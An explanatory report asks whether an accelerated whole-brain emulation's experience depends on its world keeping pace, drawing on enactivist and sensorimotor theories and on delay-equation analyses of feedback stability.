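# Enactivism and accelerated minds: does a mind that runs faster need a world that runs faster?

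## What is an accelerated mind, and why might the speed of its world matter?

An accelerated mind is one whose internal processes run faster than a human brain's. The usual example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the processes of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. On a fast enough computer, an emulated person could do a year of thinking in an afternoon, while the physical world outside kept its ordinary pace. Enactivist philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that mind and experience arise in an organism's active dealings with its surroundings. If they are right, it is not obvious what a mind would experience when its surroundings seemed almost still.

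### Emulation and the speed factor

*Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), describes emulating a brain by scanning it in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware. They distinguish this from simulation, which only has to get the outward results right. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes that lead to those results, at some chosen level of detail. It succeeds if it behaves as the original did, "possibly with a speed difference", and that possible difference is the starting point for this report.

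Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Good behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence of emulation. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected the wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The simulated fly walked highly realistically, even though they describe the combination as biologically meaningless.

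Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that doing so is "likely a few decades away". Work on flies is much further along but still incomplete. When videos of virtual flies playing computer games spread online in September 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) replied that "we have not uploaded flies", and that most of the demonstrations with traceable code lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. Two months later, *The cyborg fly* (2026) described such a loop around the wiring of two whole fly nervous systems, one female and one male, each driving a simulated body.

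A mind's speed factor, k, is how many times faster than a human brain it runs. Clock time is what an outside clock shows. Internal time is how long a human brain would need to do the same processing, which is clock time multiplied by k. At k = 1,000, one second of clock time is a thousand seconds of internal time. Internal time measures only processing, and whether the mind would also experience a thousand seconds is disputed.

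For a mind in software, k is an engineering choice. In *The Age of Em*, an economist's forecast of a society of emulated people, Hanson (2016) calls an emulation running at a thousand times human speed a "kilo-em" and one running at a thousandth a "milli-em". Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, probably over a range of at least a million times faster or slower than human speed. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, the reasoning is that doubling the speed takes about twice the computing power but about the same memory. An owner could presumably change the speed of an emulated person by moving the model to different hardware.

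The speed of light limits how far apart an accelerated mind's processors can be. Sandberg and Bostrom note that the fastest nerve fibres carry a signal across the brain in about a millisecond, and that light covers 300 kilometres in that time. The processors of an emulation at human speed can therefore sit up to 300 kilometres apart without adding delays. That distance shrinks in proportion to k, to 300 metres for a mind at k = 1,000 and 30 centimetres for one at a million. In 2008, most of the neural network models that Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than biology, at a k well below 1.

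### A falling cup

Suppose an emulation at k = 1,000 watches a person drop a cup from a height of one metre. Ignoring air resistance, the fall takes √(2h/g) seconds, where h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. That comes to 0.45 seconds on the clock and 7.5 minutes of internal time. If the person then says something that takes three seconds, the sentence lasts 50 internal minutes. If the emulation looks through a camera that swivels no faster than a human eye, a 50-millisecond glance from the cup to the person's face takes 50 internal seconds. The same multiplication for higher speeds gives these figures:

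| Event | Clock time | Internal time at k = 1,000 | At k = 10,000 | At k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movement | 50 milliseconds | 50 seconds | 8 minutes | 14 hours |
| Cup falling one metre | 0.45 seconds | 7.5 minutes | 75 minutes | 5 days |
| Short spoken sentence | 3 seconds | 50 minutes | 8 hours | 35 days |
| Working day | 8 hours | 11 months | 9 years | 913 years |

The best-known picture of such a mind comes from a passage in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes at length. Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do what a human mind does, only much faster. His simplest example is an emulation on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could finish a millennium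 of intellectual work in one working day, which agrees with the last cell of the table. Bostrom then imagines a friend dropping a teacup in front of a mind at k = 10,000. The cup falls towards the carpet "over the course of several hours", and the mind has time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

At that speed, a free fall from one metre would last about 75 internal minutes, so "several hours" overstates it. A fall lasting three internal hours would need a drop of nearly six metres. The phrase fits the whole scene better than the fall alone, since Bostrom also describes the friend's body slowly registering the accident, and a startled reaction of one clock second would last almost three internal hours.

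That discrepancy matters much less than what the examples assume about the mind's contact with the world. The mind can read a book in a few seconds if the text arrives as data. Turning the pages of a 300-page paper book, at one clock second per leaf, would take 150 seconds, or about 17 internal days of waiting. The thesis would have to be one that needs no laboratory work. Bostrom's examples all involve fast thinking and leave out the slow physical steps.

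Bostrom also assumes that the fast mind consciously experiences the cup. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, notes that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind, a practical problem it might cope with in part by being very tiny or virtual. For the world to *seem* slow, though, the mind's stream of experience must have sped up in step with its processing. Most people who think about emulations find this natural, but on an enactivist view it needs an argument.

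### What enactivists mean by dealing with the world

When someone feels for keys at the bottom of a bag, a common account is that the fingers send signals to the brain, which assembles an experience of keys from them. An enactivist would say that the rummaging is itself the perceiving, and that the brain is one part of it. *Sensorimotor subjectivity* (2012) states the general position that the human mind belongs to the whole organism in its world, and that no description of structures inside the head could fully capture it. The paper names self-regulation (the body's upkeep of itself, which shows in emotion and in being alert or tired), sensorimotor coupling, and interaction with other people as permanent and intertwined parts of mental life.

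Two systems are coupled when each continuously affects how the other changes. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase are coupled because each feels the other's pull through the sofa and adjusts to it, which changes the pull. A person watching a film is not coupled to it, since nothing the viewer does affects the film. Sensorimotor coupling is coupling between a perceiver and its surroundings, in which movement changes what reaches the senses, and what reaches the senses guides the next movement.

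A sensorimotor contingency is a lawful way in which sensory input changes with movement. The standard example is a sponge, which gives way under the fingers and, up to a point, gives way further when pressed harder. Sensorimotor theorists, whose views are close to those of the enactivists, say that feeling the sponge's softness consists in pressing it, or being ready to press it, with a practical grasp of how it will respond, rather than in having a sensation that the sponge causes in the brain.

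The words "consists in" matter most here because they express constitutive dependence, not just causal dependence. A mutual friend who introduces two strangers may cause them to shake hands, but the handshake would continue if the friend left the room. It could not exist without each stranger's hand. The handshake therefore depends causally on the friend and constitutively on the hands. Hardly anyone denies that the world causes experiences. The contentious claim is that at least some experiences depend constitutively on the world, or on the organism's exchange with it.

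If the dependence is only causal, anything that delivers the right signals to an emulation should do just as well as a real sponge, so the pace of real sponges doesn't matter. If it is constitutive, speeding up the mind alone changes only one side of the interaction. At k = 1,000, a half-second squeeze takes more than eight internal minutes. The sponge still yields by the same amount under the same force, but a person feeling a sponge normally presses, notices and presses again within a second or so. It is an open question whether the same relation between force and yielding, stretched over eight minutes, can be part of the same experience.

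The ordinary human pace may not be an accident. *Fast em bosses*, an essay on how fast emulations would want to run, observes that the small movable parts of a human body naturally oscillate with periods of a fraction of a second, and that human reaction times are on the same scale. Reacting faster might sometimes help, but it would take too many resources to be worthwhile. This argument is about efficiency and doesn't by itself bear on consciousness. But it does mean that a human brain is already tuned to a particular body, and that raising k alone undoes the tuning.

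### Four cases

"Speeding up a mind" is ambiguous, because an emulation has more than one part that can run fast or slow. In Sandberg and Bostrom's design, the brain model exchanges signals with a body, which acts in an environment. The body can be simulated in a virtual world or built as hardware in the physical one. Sandberg and Bostrom worry mainly that computers will be too weak, leaving an emulation slower than biology and unable to deal with the physical world in real time. If the environment is virtual, they have an easy solution, which is to slow it by the same factor. A fast mind would have the opposite mismatch, with the physical world too slow for it, and there are more ways to handle that.

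- A fast mind with an ordinary body in an ordinary world. An emulation at k = 1,000 controls a robot of human size, with motors as quick as human muscles. It decides to reach for the cup, and the arm takes many internal minutes to get there.
- A fast mind with a fast body in an ordinary world. The arm now keeps up with the decision, and so do the eyes. The cup still needs 7.5 internal minutes to fall, and people still take most of an internal hour to finish a sentence.
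- A fast mind in a matched world, where body and surroundings speed up by the same factor as the mind. In practice this means virtual reality, where a programmer can make a cup fall one metre in 0.45 internal seconds. Hanson expects most emulated people to live and work in places of this kind.
- A fast mind with no world. The emulation runs, but receives no input and moves nothing.

A fast mind in an ordinary body is different from a mind with no world, even when k is very large. At k = 1,000,000, a single spoken sentence lasts more than an internal month, and for long stretches nothing the mind does has any noticeable effect. But the mind still receives a signal from its camera, even if the view hardly changes, and the world still responds to its actions, though very slowly. An enactivist could therefore reasonably judge a slow loop differently from a missing one.

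### End, change or no difference

We can isolate the effect of speed by starting with an emulation at k = 1 in an ordinary body and assuming that it has experiences much like a human being's. (Readers who think software could never have experiences will reject this assumption, and the software's speed will hardly matter to them.) We then raise k to 1,000 without changing the body or the world. Each state of the emulated brain still leads to the next by the same rules, but much less arrives from outside between one state and the next, and the mind must wait much longer for its actions to have results. Does this mismatch end the mind's experience, change it, or leave it unchanged?

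"Leave it alone" means that the mind goes on experiencing as fully as before, for the whole of its internal time, but watches a slow scene, like a person watching a glacier. The scene would still look different, since a cup hanging in the air doesn't look like a cup that drops. On this answer, one clock hour at k = 1,000 holds a thousand hours of experience. "Change" means that experience continues but loses or alters something that depended on a prompt response from the world. For example, things might stop feeling solid or within reach while thought and memory carried on. "End" means that the processing continues but nobody experiences anything, so the thousand internal hours count for nothing in any estimate of how well or badly the emulation's life is going.

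The enactivist worry is about how fast the mind runs relative to the things it deals with. Some theories give a different reason to doubt accelerated experience. They tie experience to absolute physical timing, so a process running at the wrong rate by an outside clock would not be conscious, whatever its surroundings. In a matched world, where the surroundings speed up as much as the mind, the enactivist worry about speed would no longer apply, but the objection from absolute timing would be just as strong.

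## How strongly do enactivists tie experience to interaction with the world?

Enactivists differ on which dealings with the world a mind needs and when it needs them. For an accelerated mind, those differences matter more than the general doctrine. Four claims often run together:

- History: a mind can have experiences only if it, or the brain it came from, interacted with a world in the past.
- Know-how: a mind must still have a practical grasp of how its sensory input would change if it moved.
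- Ongoing interaction: a mind must be using that grasp now, in a live exchange with its surroundings.
- Life: whatever does the interacting must be a living, self-maintaining organism.

Most enactivists hold several of these at once, and some of the central texts slide from one to another.

### A scrambled submarine

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, gave the sensorimotor theory its best-known form. They compare the brain to a team of engineers steering a remote-controlled vessel around the wreck of the Titanic, after a sea monster has mixed up the connections in the control cable. The lights on the engineers' panel still flicker, but nobody knows which belong to a camera, the sonar or a robot arm. The engineers can only find out by pressing levers and watching what changes, because each kind of sensor responds to movement in its own pattern.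 O'Regan and Noë think the brain is in much the same position. Nothing in a nerve signal marks it as coming from an eye or an ear, and some signals are visual because of the way they change when the body moves.

O'Regan and Noë hold that seeing differs from hearing because different laws govern how each changes as we move. When the eyes turn, the image on the retina shifts and its lines change curvature. Walking forward makes the image expand, and blinking blanks it out. Blinking doesn't affect a sound, but turning the head changes the delay between its arrival at the two ears, and walking towards its source makes it louder without raising its pitch. Similarly, riding a horse feels different from riding a motorcycle because the activities differ, not because horse riding has a hidden essence. They think this explanation is better than pointing to a brain area, since it remains unclear why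 activity in one patch of cortex should feel like seeing and activity in another like hearing.

Some of the laws relating movement to appearance depend on the object. For example, walking around a pitcher makes its handle disappear behind the body and then reappear. O'Regan and Noë even identify the visual quality of shape with "the set of all potential distortions" that a shape undergoes when it or the viewer moves.

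A perceiver also needs what O'Regan and Noë call mastery of these laws. Their example is a missile homing in on an aeroplane. If the missile turns left, the plane's image shifts right, and if the missile slows down, the image shrinks. A working guidance system uses these regularities to stay on target, while a broken one still receives the camera image but no longer uses it properly. But mastery isn't enough for awareness. A driver deep in conversation steers by the car ahead without noticing that it is red, and becomes aware of the colour only by using it in thought, speech or planning. They say the same would apply to a machine, so their theory doesn't require a perceiver to be alive.

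### Does the know-how still fit?

If a person's know-how about the behavior of sponges and pitchers lies in the brain's wiring, an accurate emulation has it too, and raising k does not erase it. It is harder to say whether know-how acquired at human speed still applies when the world moves a thousand times slower relative to the emulation.

It seems to fit shape well. The set of possible distortions doesn't depend on speed, and a pitcher's handle disappears behind the same side whether going around it takes two seconds or half an hour. Hearing is different because one of its laws involves time. Sound reaches the far ear at most about two-thirds of a millisecond after the near one, and the brain uses that delay to locate the source. At k = 1,000 the delay grows to as much as two-thirds of an internal second, so an emulation listening through two microphones would presumably hear two separate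 sounds.

People have trouble perceiving when their know-how suddenly stops fitting. *Précis of Action in Perception* (Noë, 2006) describes an experiment by Kohler in which a volunteer wore prism spectacles that changed how the visual scene moved when he moved his head. Walls seemed to slant down to the road, and a truck seemed to bend. The light reaching his eyes was as sharp as ever, so Noë concludes that his sensations were fine but his understanding of them had failed. Noë calls this experiential blindness, though it was only partial, since the volunteer could still recognise trucks and trees.

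Most wearers of such lenses recover, though not all studies have found this. Myin and Degenaar write in *Enactive Vision* that people wearing inverting glasses usually take six to ten days to relearn where things are. When experimenters used a chin rest to stop head movements, wearers adapted very little, and apparently not in vision at all. Recovery therefore seems to depend more on looking around than on the passage of time. Suppose an emulation at k = 1,000 needed as much looking around as a human wearer, and its robot head turned no faster than a human head. Six to ten clock days of practice would then take 16 to 27 internal years, by a rough calculation that none of these philosophers makes. Nobody knows whether a change of pace would disrupt perception as badly as a change of direction does, but even a mind with all its human know-how intact could spend a long time perceiving poorly.

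### Doing without knowledge

The philosopher Daniel Hutto thinks O'Regan and Noë should never have talked of knowledge. In *Knowing what*, Hutto (2005) accepts that the laws of each sense shape what experience is like, but notices how often they write of the brain "judging" or "concluding" something. Those words suit a brain that stores facts and consults them, which is the picture they wanted to replace. A system can follow laws without knowing them, just as a rock falls without having mastered the law of gravity and lungs breathe without knowing how.

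Hutto also objects to the missile example. O'Regan and Noë grant that even a broken guidance system has "a kind of ineffectual mastery", and Hutto asks why it shouldn't count as having perfectly good mastery of a different set of laws, the ones its actual behaviour follows. O'Regan and Noë could answer that mastery is relative to a purpose, since they say it makes sense only in a system's habitual setting. But their 2001 paper gives no way to tell whether an emulation's habitual setting is the human-paced world in which its original learned to see or the slow one it now inhabits.

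Hutto and Erik Myin later defended what they call radical enactivism, most fully in a 2013 book. *Enactivism and the cognitivist triad*, a doctoral dissertation by Mendes Gonçalves (2025), reconstructs their main argument. Smoke varies reliably with fire, but it isn't true or false. In the same way, a brain state can vary reliably with something outside without describing it, and Hutto and Myin see no natural process that turns this kind of variation into description. They conclude that basic perception involves no inner description of the world. Noë, in a 2021 restatement of the enactive approach, was not persuaded that this more radical programme could succeed.

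Radical enactivists explain experience by an organism's history of interaction with the world, instead of by the knowledge that sensorimotor theorists had appealed to. For Myin and Degenaar, an organism that has interacted with the world for long enough becomes attuned to it, which means it is sensitive to how stimulation changes with movement. This attunement doesn't describe anything, just as a bird's wing is suited to the air without describing it. They call dreams, mental images and the experiences of paralysed people "derivative", meaning that their character depends almost entirely on past interaction.

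On this view, running a mind faster can't undermine its experience, because raising k doesn't change its past. Copying might, because only the original has ever squeezed a sponge. But Myin and Degenaar hold that the past affects experience through the lasting changes it leaves in the organism. An emulation that reproduces those changes should therefore be attuned too. Someone who insisted that a mind needs its own history would be objecting to copies at any speed. An accelerated mind looks like another case of derivative experience. At k = 1,000 it receives a thousandth of the usual input per internal second, so its past would have to account for far more of what it experiences.

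### When is an exchange going on now?

O'Regan and Noë write that mastery must be "exercised now", so know-how alone is not enough for seeing. Everyone has learned the laws of countless objects, and without this condition anyone who had mastered the look of pitchers would see pitchers all the time. Similarly, a missile might store programs for tracking many kinds of plane while following only one of them.

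It is much less clear what counts as exercising mastery. O'Regan and Noë borrow an example from the neuroscientist Donald MacKay, in which a blind person holds a bottle still. Because nothing rubs against the skin, most of the sensation soon fades, but the person still feels a bottle. They explain this by what would happen if the hand slid up towards the neck or down to the label. So the person counts as exercising mastery while doing almost nothing. Noë is similarly ambiguous in the summary of his own book, where he writes that what we perceive depends on "what we do (or what we know how to do)" and then that it depends on what we are ready to do. These are three different conditions. An emulation waiting eight minutes for a sponge to yield knows how to squeeze and is ready to squeeze harder, but it may not be doing anything that a human would recognise as feeling a sponge.

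In *Experience of the world in time*, Noë (2006) requires more than readiness, describing experiences as activities that unfold over time. A listener at the opera experiences a soprano's long high note by keeping in touch with the singer as she holds it. The whole experience does not exist at any one instant, just as the whole note does not.

In *Experience without the head* (2006), a book chapter, Noë imagines an exact duplicate of his brain as it is at one moment. If experience is an activity of skilful probing that takes time, matching his brain at that moment is not enough to give the duplicate experience. Any experience it comes to have will depend on its going on to interact with an environment, and Noë sees little reason to expect that experience to resemble his own unless the environment also resembles his. Clark (2009) quotes this passage in *Spreading the Joy* in order to dispute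 it.

This argument combines two ideas, that experience takes time and that interaction must fill that time. Many people who locate consciousness entirely in the brain would accept the first, and an accelerated mind can satisfy it by running for as long as anyone likes. Clark denies the second, on the grounds that a freak accident could duplicate a whole sequence of brain states as easily as a single one. But even if Noë is right, an emulation at k = 1,000 is still interacting with its surroundings, and Noë's argument does not establish how much interaction an experience needs, or whether to measure it by the world's clock or the mind's.

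In another passage that Clark quotes, Noë describes experience as "comparable to the playing of a game, or a dance". The two comparisons suggest different answers for an accelerated mind. Chess can be played by post, with a week between moves, but a dance is no longer a waltz if one partner needs a quarter of an hour for every step. If perceiving is like chess, an accelerated mind goes on perceiving, with long pauses for thought. If it is like waltzing, perceiving becomes impossible when the world is slow enough, and the mind would have to rely on thought and memory.

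The same problem affects Noë's account of hidden things. When we look at a tomato, we have a sense of its far side, which Noë says is because the far side is available now, since we could move to bring it into view. Noë has also compared the world to a remote server whose contents seem to be on our desktop because we can call them up at will. For an emulation with a human-speed body, leaning over to see the back of the tomato might take one clock second, which is about 17 internal minutes at k = 1,000. It is hard to say whether something 17 minutes away is available "now". The far side might seem less like part of a thing in view and more like something the mind only believes is there. The emulation would also no longer hear the soprano's high C as a note, because its roughly 1,050 vibrations per second would arrive at about one per internal second, far too slow for a human brain to hear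 as a pitch.

These examples suggest that a slow exchange would change experience before ending it, and Noë's treatment of substitute senses fits that. In one such system, a camera drives an array of vibrators on a blind person's skin. With practice, users who control the camera themselves begin to perceive objects at a distance from their bodies. Noë argues that this resembles vision to the extent that the two follow the same pattern of movement and stimulation, with no sharp line between vision and something else. By the same reasoning, an accelerated mind's seeing would become less and less like ours as k rises. Noë's work doesn't establish that the mind would have no experience at all, because that conclusion requires a minimum pace below which contact no longer counts, and Noë doesn't propose one.

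### Must the perceiver be alive?

The older branch of enactivism began with *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. It is based on biology, and its model is the living cell. Chemical reactions inside a cell build its membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that the reactions need. Varela and Humberto Maturana called this self-production autopoiesis. Because a cell can fail to maintain itself, some things are good for it and others bad. Mendes Gonçalves uses an example from Thompson to explain this: sugar is food only when there is a bacterium that swims towards it and lives on it. Enactivists call this sense-making, and they regard it as the simplest form of mind.

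Thompson ties interaction with the world to feeling as well as behaviour. *Sensorimotor subjectivity* describes self-regulation as essential to being alive and to being sentient. *Brain in a vat or body in a world* (2012), which Thompson wrote with Diego Cosmelli, argues that even the minimal biological basis of consciousness includes bodily processes outside the skull.

An emulated brain does badly by this standard. In *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007) argue that if a designer has fully specified what a system is, and the system cannot rebuild itself by its own actions, it can only follow the laws of its design. Such a system isn't autonomous in their sense, however lifelike its behaviour. The first condition arguably doesn't fit an emulation, whose structure comes from a living person and isn't designed from scratch. But the second does, because an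 emulation doesn't rebuild itself. Other people pay for its electricity and replace its chips. If that rules out experience, it does so at human speed as much as at k = 1,000, and speeding up the surroundings won't help.

Di Paolo and colleagues say that something has value for a system when it affects the survival of a precarious, self-sustaining process that gives the system its identity. Metabolism is their clearest example. They ask whether there could be other such processes, including some that don't depend on living things, and describe the question as far from settled.

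### Could software count as alive?

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, regardless of what the system is made of. Most people who expect emulations to have minds assume something like this. The usual argument that enactivists can't be functionalists is that enactivists say only living things have minds, while functionalists say the material doesn't matter, so they can't both be right.

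Mendes Gonçalves thinks the argument fails because enactivists already define life by its organisation. Animals have nothing quite like the clear boundary that a cell makes for itself, since skin doesn't select what to take in as a membrane does. To cover animals, enactivists fell back on a looser notion, autonomy, which requires only that a system's processes sustain one another. Mendes Gonçalves regards that as a functionalist move. It means that the whole organisation of a living thing, not an isolated belief or pain, can exist in many materials, and that a silicon system with this organisation would be both alive and capable of cognition.

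This seems right, but showing that enactivism doesn't rule out silicon doesn't show that any emulation qualifies. A self-maintaining system must actually maintain itself, whatever it is made of, and a brain model on a rented server does not. A more ambitious emulation might include the body down to its cells, with simulated membranes holding in simulated reactions. It is unclear whether this would be self-maintenance or only a simulation of it. Di Paolo and colleagues require the processes to sustain one another "at some level of description", a condition that simulated cells might meet. They also require the system to be precarious, and a cell that a technician can restore from a backup isn't obviously at risk. Mendes Gonçalves says that larger autonomous systems must rest on living cells or something functionally equivalent to them, which leaves open whether a simulated cell is equivalent.

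If the answer is no, enactivists of this kind can ignore the accelerated mind. If it is yes, they face their own question about speed, because self-maintenance also happens at a certain pace. At human speed, a self-maintaining robot whose battery lasts eight hours would have to look for power about as often as a person looks for a meal. With its mind at k = 1,000 and its body unchanged, it could go 11 internal months between charges. Its needs would be the same, but for nearly all of its internal time none of them would be pressing. If things matter to a mind because it has to keep itself going, it is unclear how much anything would matter to this one from one internal day to the next.

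## What happens to the loop between mind and world when only the mind speeds up?

When only the mind speeds up, part of the loop from movement to sensation and back runs faster and the rest does not. Enactivists disagree about whether an exchange with the world that has slowed relative to the mind still counts as perceiving. But we can work out mathematically which regularities in the loop still hold without first settling what experience is.

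### Five equations for one loop

Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies*, describe a perceiver and its surroundings as five quantities that change together. They wanted a precise meaning for "sensorimotor contingency", a term that O'Regan and Noë had mostly explained through examples. Angulo and Acevedo-Valle, in *On Dynamical Systems for Sensorimotor Contingencies. A First Approach from Control Engineering*, write the equations out for engineers. Apart from a change of two letters, they are:

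- Environment: de/dt = E(e, p)
- Sensors: ds/dt = S(e, a)
- Internal state: da/dt = A(a, s)
- Motor commands: dm/dt = M(a)
- Body: dp/dt = B(m, e)

Each left-hand side is a rate of change per second of clock time, and each capital letter stands for the rule that sets that rate. When an emulation reaches for a cup with a robot arm, e includes the cup's position, s is the camera's signal, a is the activity of the emulated brain, m is the commands to the motors, and p is the robot's posture. The loop closes when the posture affects the environment, for instance when the arm pushes the cup.

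Buhrmann and colleagues use these equations to separate four things people have meant by a contingency. One of these, the sensorimotor environment, is how input would change under every possible movement, whatever the perceiver actually does. To isolate it, they delete the equation for motor commands, so the commands can take any value regardless of what the brain is doing. For a sponge held between finger and thumb, the sensorimotor environment includes how pressure rises as the grip closes and vanishes when the fingers are further apart than the sponge is wide.

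The sensorimotor habitat is the set of paths the perceiver can take once the loop is closed again. Someone might squeeze a sponge until it resists with a certain force, relax until the pressure falls to some minimum, and then squeeze again. The sponge and the hand limit which rhythms are possible, but they don't determine which one the person follows.

A sensorimotor coordination is a reliable pattern within the habitat that helps with a task. If the task is to tell soft sponges from hard ones, squeezing them rhythmically is a coordination, because the distance the fingers travel before they turn back shows how soft the sponge is. Lightly stroking the sponge would not help. Buhrmann and colleagues apply this to O'Regan and Noë's broken missile, which may fly along stable paths, but those paths aren't coordinations if they don't keep it tracking the aeroplane.

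Finally, a sensorimotor strategy organises coordinations according to some standard, such as speed or accuracy. A worker sorting thousands of sponges might squeeze each one once, while a more careful tester would squeeze each several times.

### Speeding up everything, or only the mind

Let x stand for all five quantities together and F for all five rules, so that the whole loop obeys dx/dt = F(x). Multiplying every rate by k gives dx/dt = kF(x). If x(t) is any history of the original loop, then y(t) = x(kt) runs through it k times faster. By the chain rule, dy/dt = k·F(x(kt)) = kF(y), so y is a history of the faster loop, and it passes through the same states in the same order. A matched world would therefore preserve the paths of the original loop, and with them all four kinds of contingency.

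The proof covers only what is in the equations. Buhrmann and colleagues note that the rules may also depend directly on time, as they would if a lamp switched on at noon, in which case the lamp's schedule has to speed up too. Any delay has to shrink by a factor of k, and random disturbances have to arrive k times as often. A programmer who sped up a virtual room but left an ordinary network lag between the room and the brain would not get the same paths.

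If k multiplies only A and M, the rules that belong to the emulated brain, then the brain's state moves by kA, instead of A, for every E that the environment moves. Wherever both are changing, the combined system therefore moves in a different direction than before. Choosing a different clock can't undo this, because a clock rescales every rate by the same factor. In internal time, the brain runs at its normal speed, while its body and world run at 1/k of theirs.

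States of rest are an exception. If nothing in the loop is changing, every rate is zero, so speeding up the mind by a factor of k changes nothing. An idealised tracker that points its camera at a still cup can keep doing so however fast it runs. But it might not return to the cup after a small disturbance, because stability depends on how the mind's rates compare with the world's.

### Which contingencies survive?

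The sensorimotor environment doesn't change when only the mind speeds up, since its definition leaves out the brain's internal activity. Buhrmann and colleagues call it "atemporal". Angulo and Acevedo-Valle think this is too simple, because a body's posture depends on its surroundings and on earlier commands as well as the present one, so it can't be held constant while the commands vary. In their version, the relation between command and input includes the time the body takes to respond. That time is the same on the clock at every k, but at k = 1,000 it is a thousand times longer for the mind.

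The habitat depends on the brain's activity, so it generally changes. A simulation by Buhrmann and colleagues shows how much can depend on relative speed. Their agent moved along a circular track and had one distance sensor and a network of two artificial neurons. An evolutionary algorithm tuned the network until the agent approached narrow bumps and avoided wide ones. The bumps varied in height and position, so the agent could not tell narrow from wide with a single sensor reading and had to move to find out.

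With its input held fixed, the network always settled into one of two outputs, forward at about 0.6 units per second or backward at about 0.2. Near a narrow bump it never settled, because each movement changed the input before the network had finished responding to the last change. The agent rocked back and forth beside the peak, and this coordination kept it there. The rocking arose only from the agent and the track together, and it depended on the neurons and the input changing at similar speeds.

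Buhrmann and colleagues did not speed up the neurons alone, but their equations suggest what would happen. Faster neurons would come closer to settling before the input changed, so the rocking would change form or might stop. The network's input is the rate at which the sensor reading changes. If a network accelerated by k = 1,000 measured that rate in internal time, a bump would register a thousandth as strongly. The agent might then never change direction and glide past both wide and narrow bumps.

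Other coordinations are more robust. The sponge-squeezer turns back at a certain resistance, not after a certain time. An accelerated mind could still do this, and the distance its fingers travelled would still show how soft the sponge was. It might even turn back closer to the intended resistance, since its fingers would move less while it reacted. But its strategy would probably change, because each squeeze would take minutes of internal time, and a tester who cared about its own time would have good reason to squeeze only once.

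### A tracker that overcorrects

Suppose an emulation is trying to keep a camera pointed at a cup. Let x be the angle between the camera's direction and the cup. The emulation looks at the latest image and sends the camera's motor a small nudge towards the cup, in proportion to the error it sees. The image takes time to arrive and the motor takes time to respond, so each correction answers to an error that is d seconds old:

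x′(t) = −g x(t − d)

Here x′(t) is the rate at which the error changes, and g, the gain, is how strongly the emulation corrects per second of clock time. Say that at human speed it sends 100 nudges a second, each 3% of the error it sees, and that the delay is a tenth of a second. Then g = 3 per second, d = 0.1 seconds and gd = 0.3. (These numbers are made up for illustration.)

The product gd determines how the tracker behaves. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, gives the boundaries. Up to 1/e (about 0.37), the error dies away smoothly. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the camera overshoots and swings back, but the swings die out. Above π/2, the swings grow.

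The course notes *Delay equations in biology* find the upper limit by looking for an oscillation that neither grows nor shrinks. If the error is sin(ωt), its rate of change is ω cos(ωt), while the delayed correction is −g sin(ωt − ωd). These match at every moment only if g = ω and the delay d is a quarter of a cycle, which means ωd = π/2. So gd = π/2.

If the mind runs at k = 2, it sends 200 nudges per clock second, so g doubles. The delay stays the same, because in this example it is all in the camera and the motor. Solving the equation for several cases gives:

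| Case | g (per second) | d (seconds) | gd | What the camera does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Closes in smoothly |
| Mind alone at k = 2 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Overshoots, with each swing about a ninth the size of the last |
| Mind alone at k = 6 | 18 | 0.1 | 1.8 | Swings ever more widely, by about 45% per cycle |
| Mind, camera and motor at k = 6 | 18 | 0.017 | 0.3 | Closes in smoothly, six times sooner |

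The product gd is roughly how much of the error the emulation tries to correct before it can see the effect of its first adjustment. This is 30% at human speed and 180% at k = 6, because the emulation keeps responding to an error that it has already dealt with. With these numbers, overshooting begins just above k = 1.2 and tracking becomes unstable just above k = 5.2, a very modest speed for an emulation. A real motor has a top speed, so the swings would eventually stop growing, but the camera would still sweep back and forth across the cup.

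Some extra speed helps. At k = 2, the error dies away in less clock time than at human speed, despite the overshoot. Engineers often want a controller that is faster than the thing it controls. Problems arise when the controller acts repeatedly before the results of its earlier actions arrive.

Living animals face the same problem. Demarchi, Coraggioso and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic coding leads to adaptive stabilization in the presence of sensorimotor delays*, held tiny transparent fish in place above a moving pattern that made them seem to drift in a current. A virtual reality system moved the pattern in response to the fish's tail movements, so a fish could cancel the drift by swimming. Its speed wavered about one and a half times a second, and the delay equation explained the wavering well. The total delay was about 150 milliseconds, with 90 inside the fish and 60 in the equipment.

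That split matters for an accelerated mind because the part of the delay inside the mind shrinks. If only the fish's nervous system ran six times faster, the total delay would fall from 150 to 75 milliseconds and its corrections would build up six times as fast. The product of gain and delay would therefore triple instead of rising sixfold. At k = 1,000 it would still rise about 400-fold, because almost all the remaining delay would be in the equipment.

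### Turning down the corrections

An accelerated tracker can restore stability by making smaller corrections. At k = 6, if each correction is 0.5% of the visible error instead of 3%, g falls back to 3 per clock second and gd to 0.3. Measured in clock time, the camera would then move as it did at human speed.

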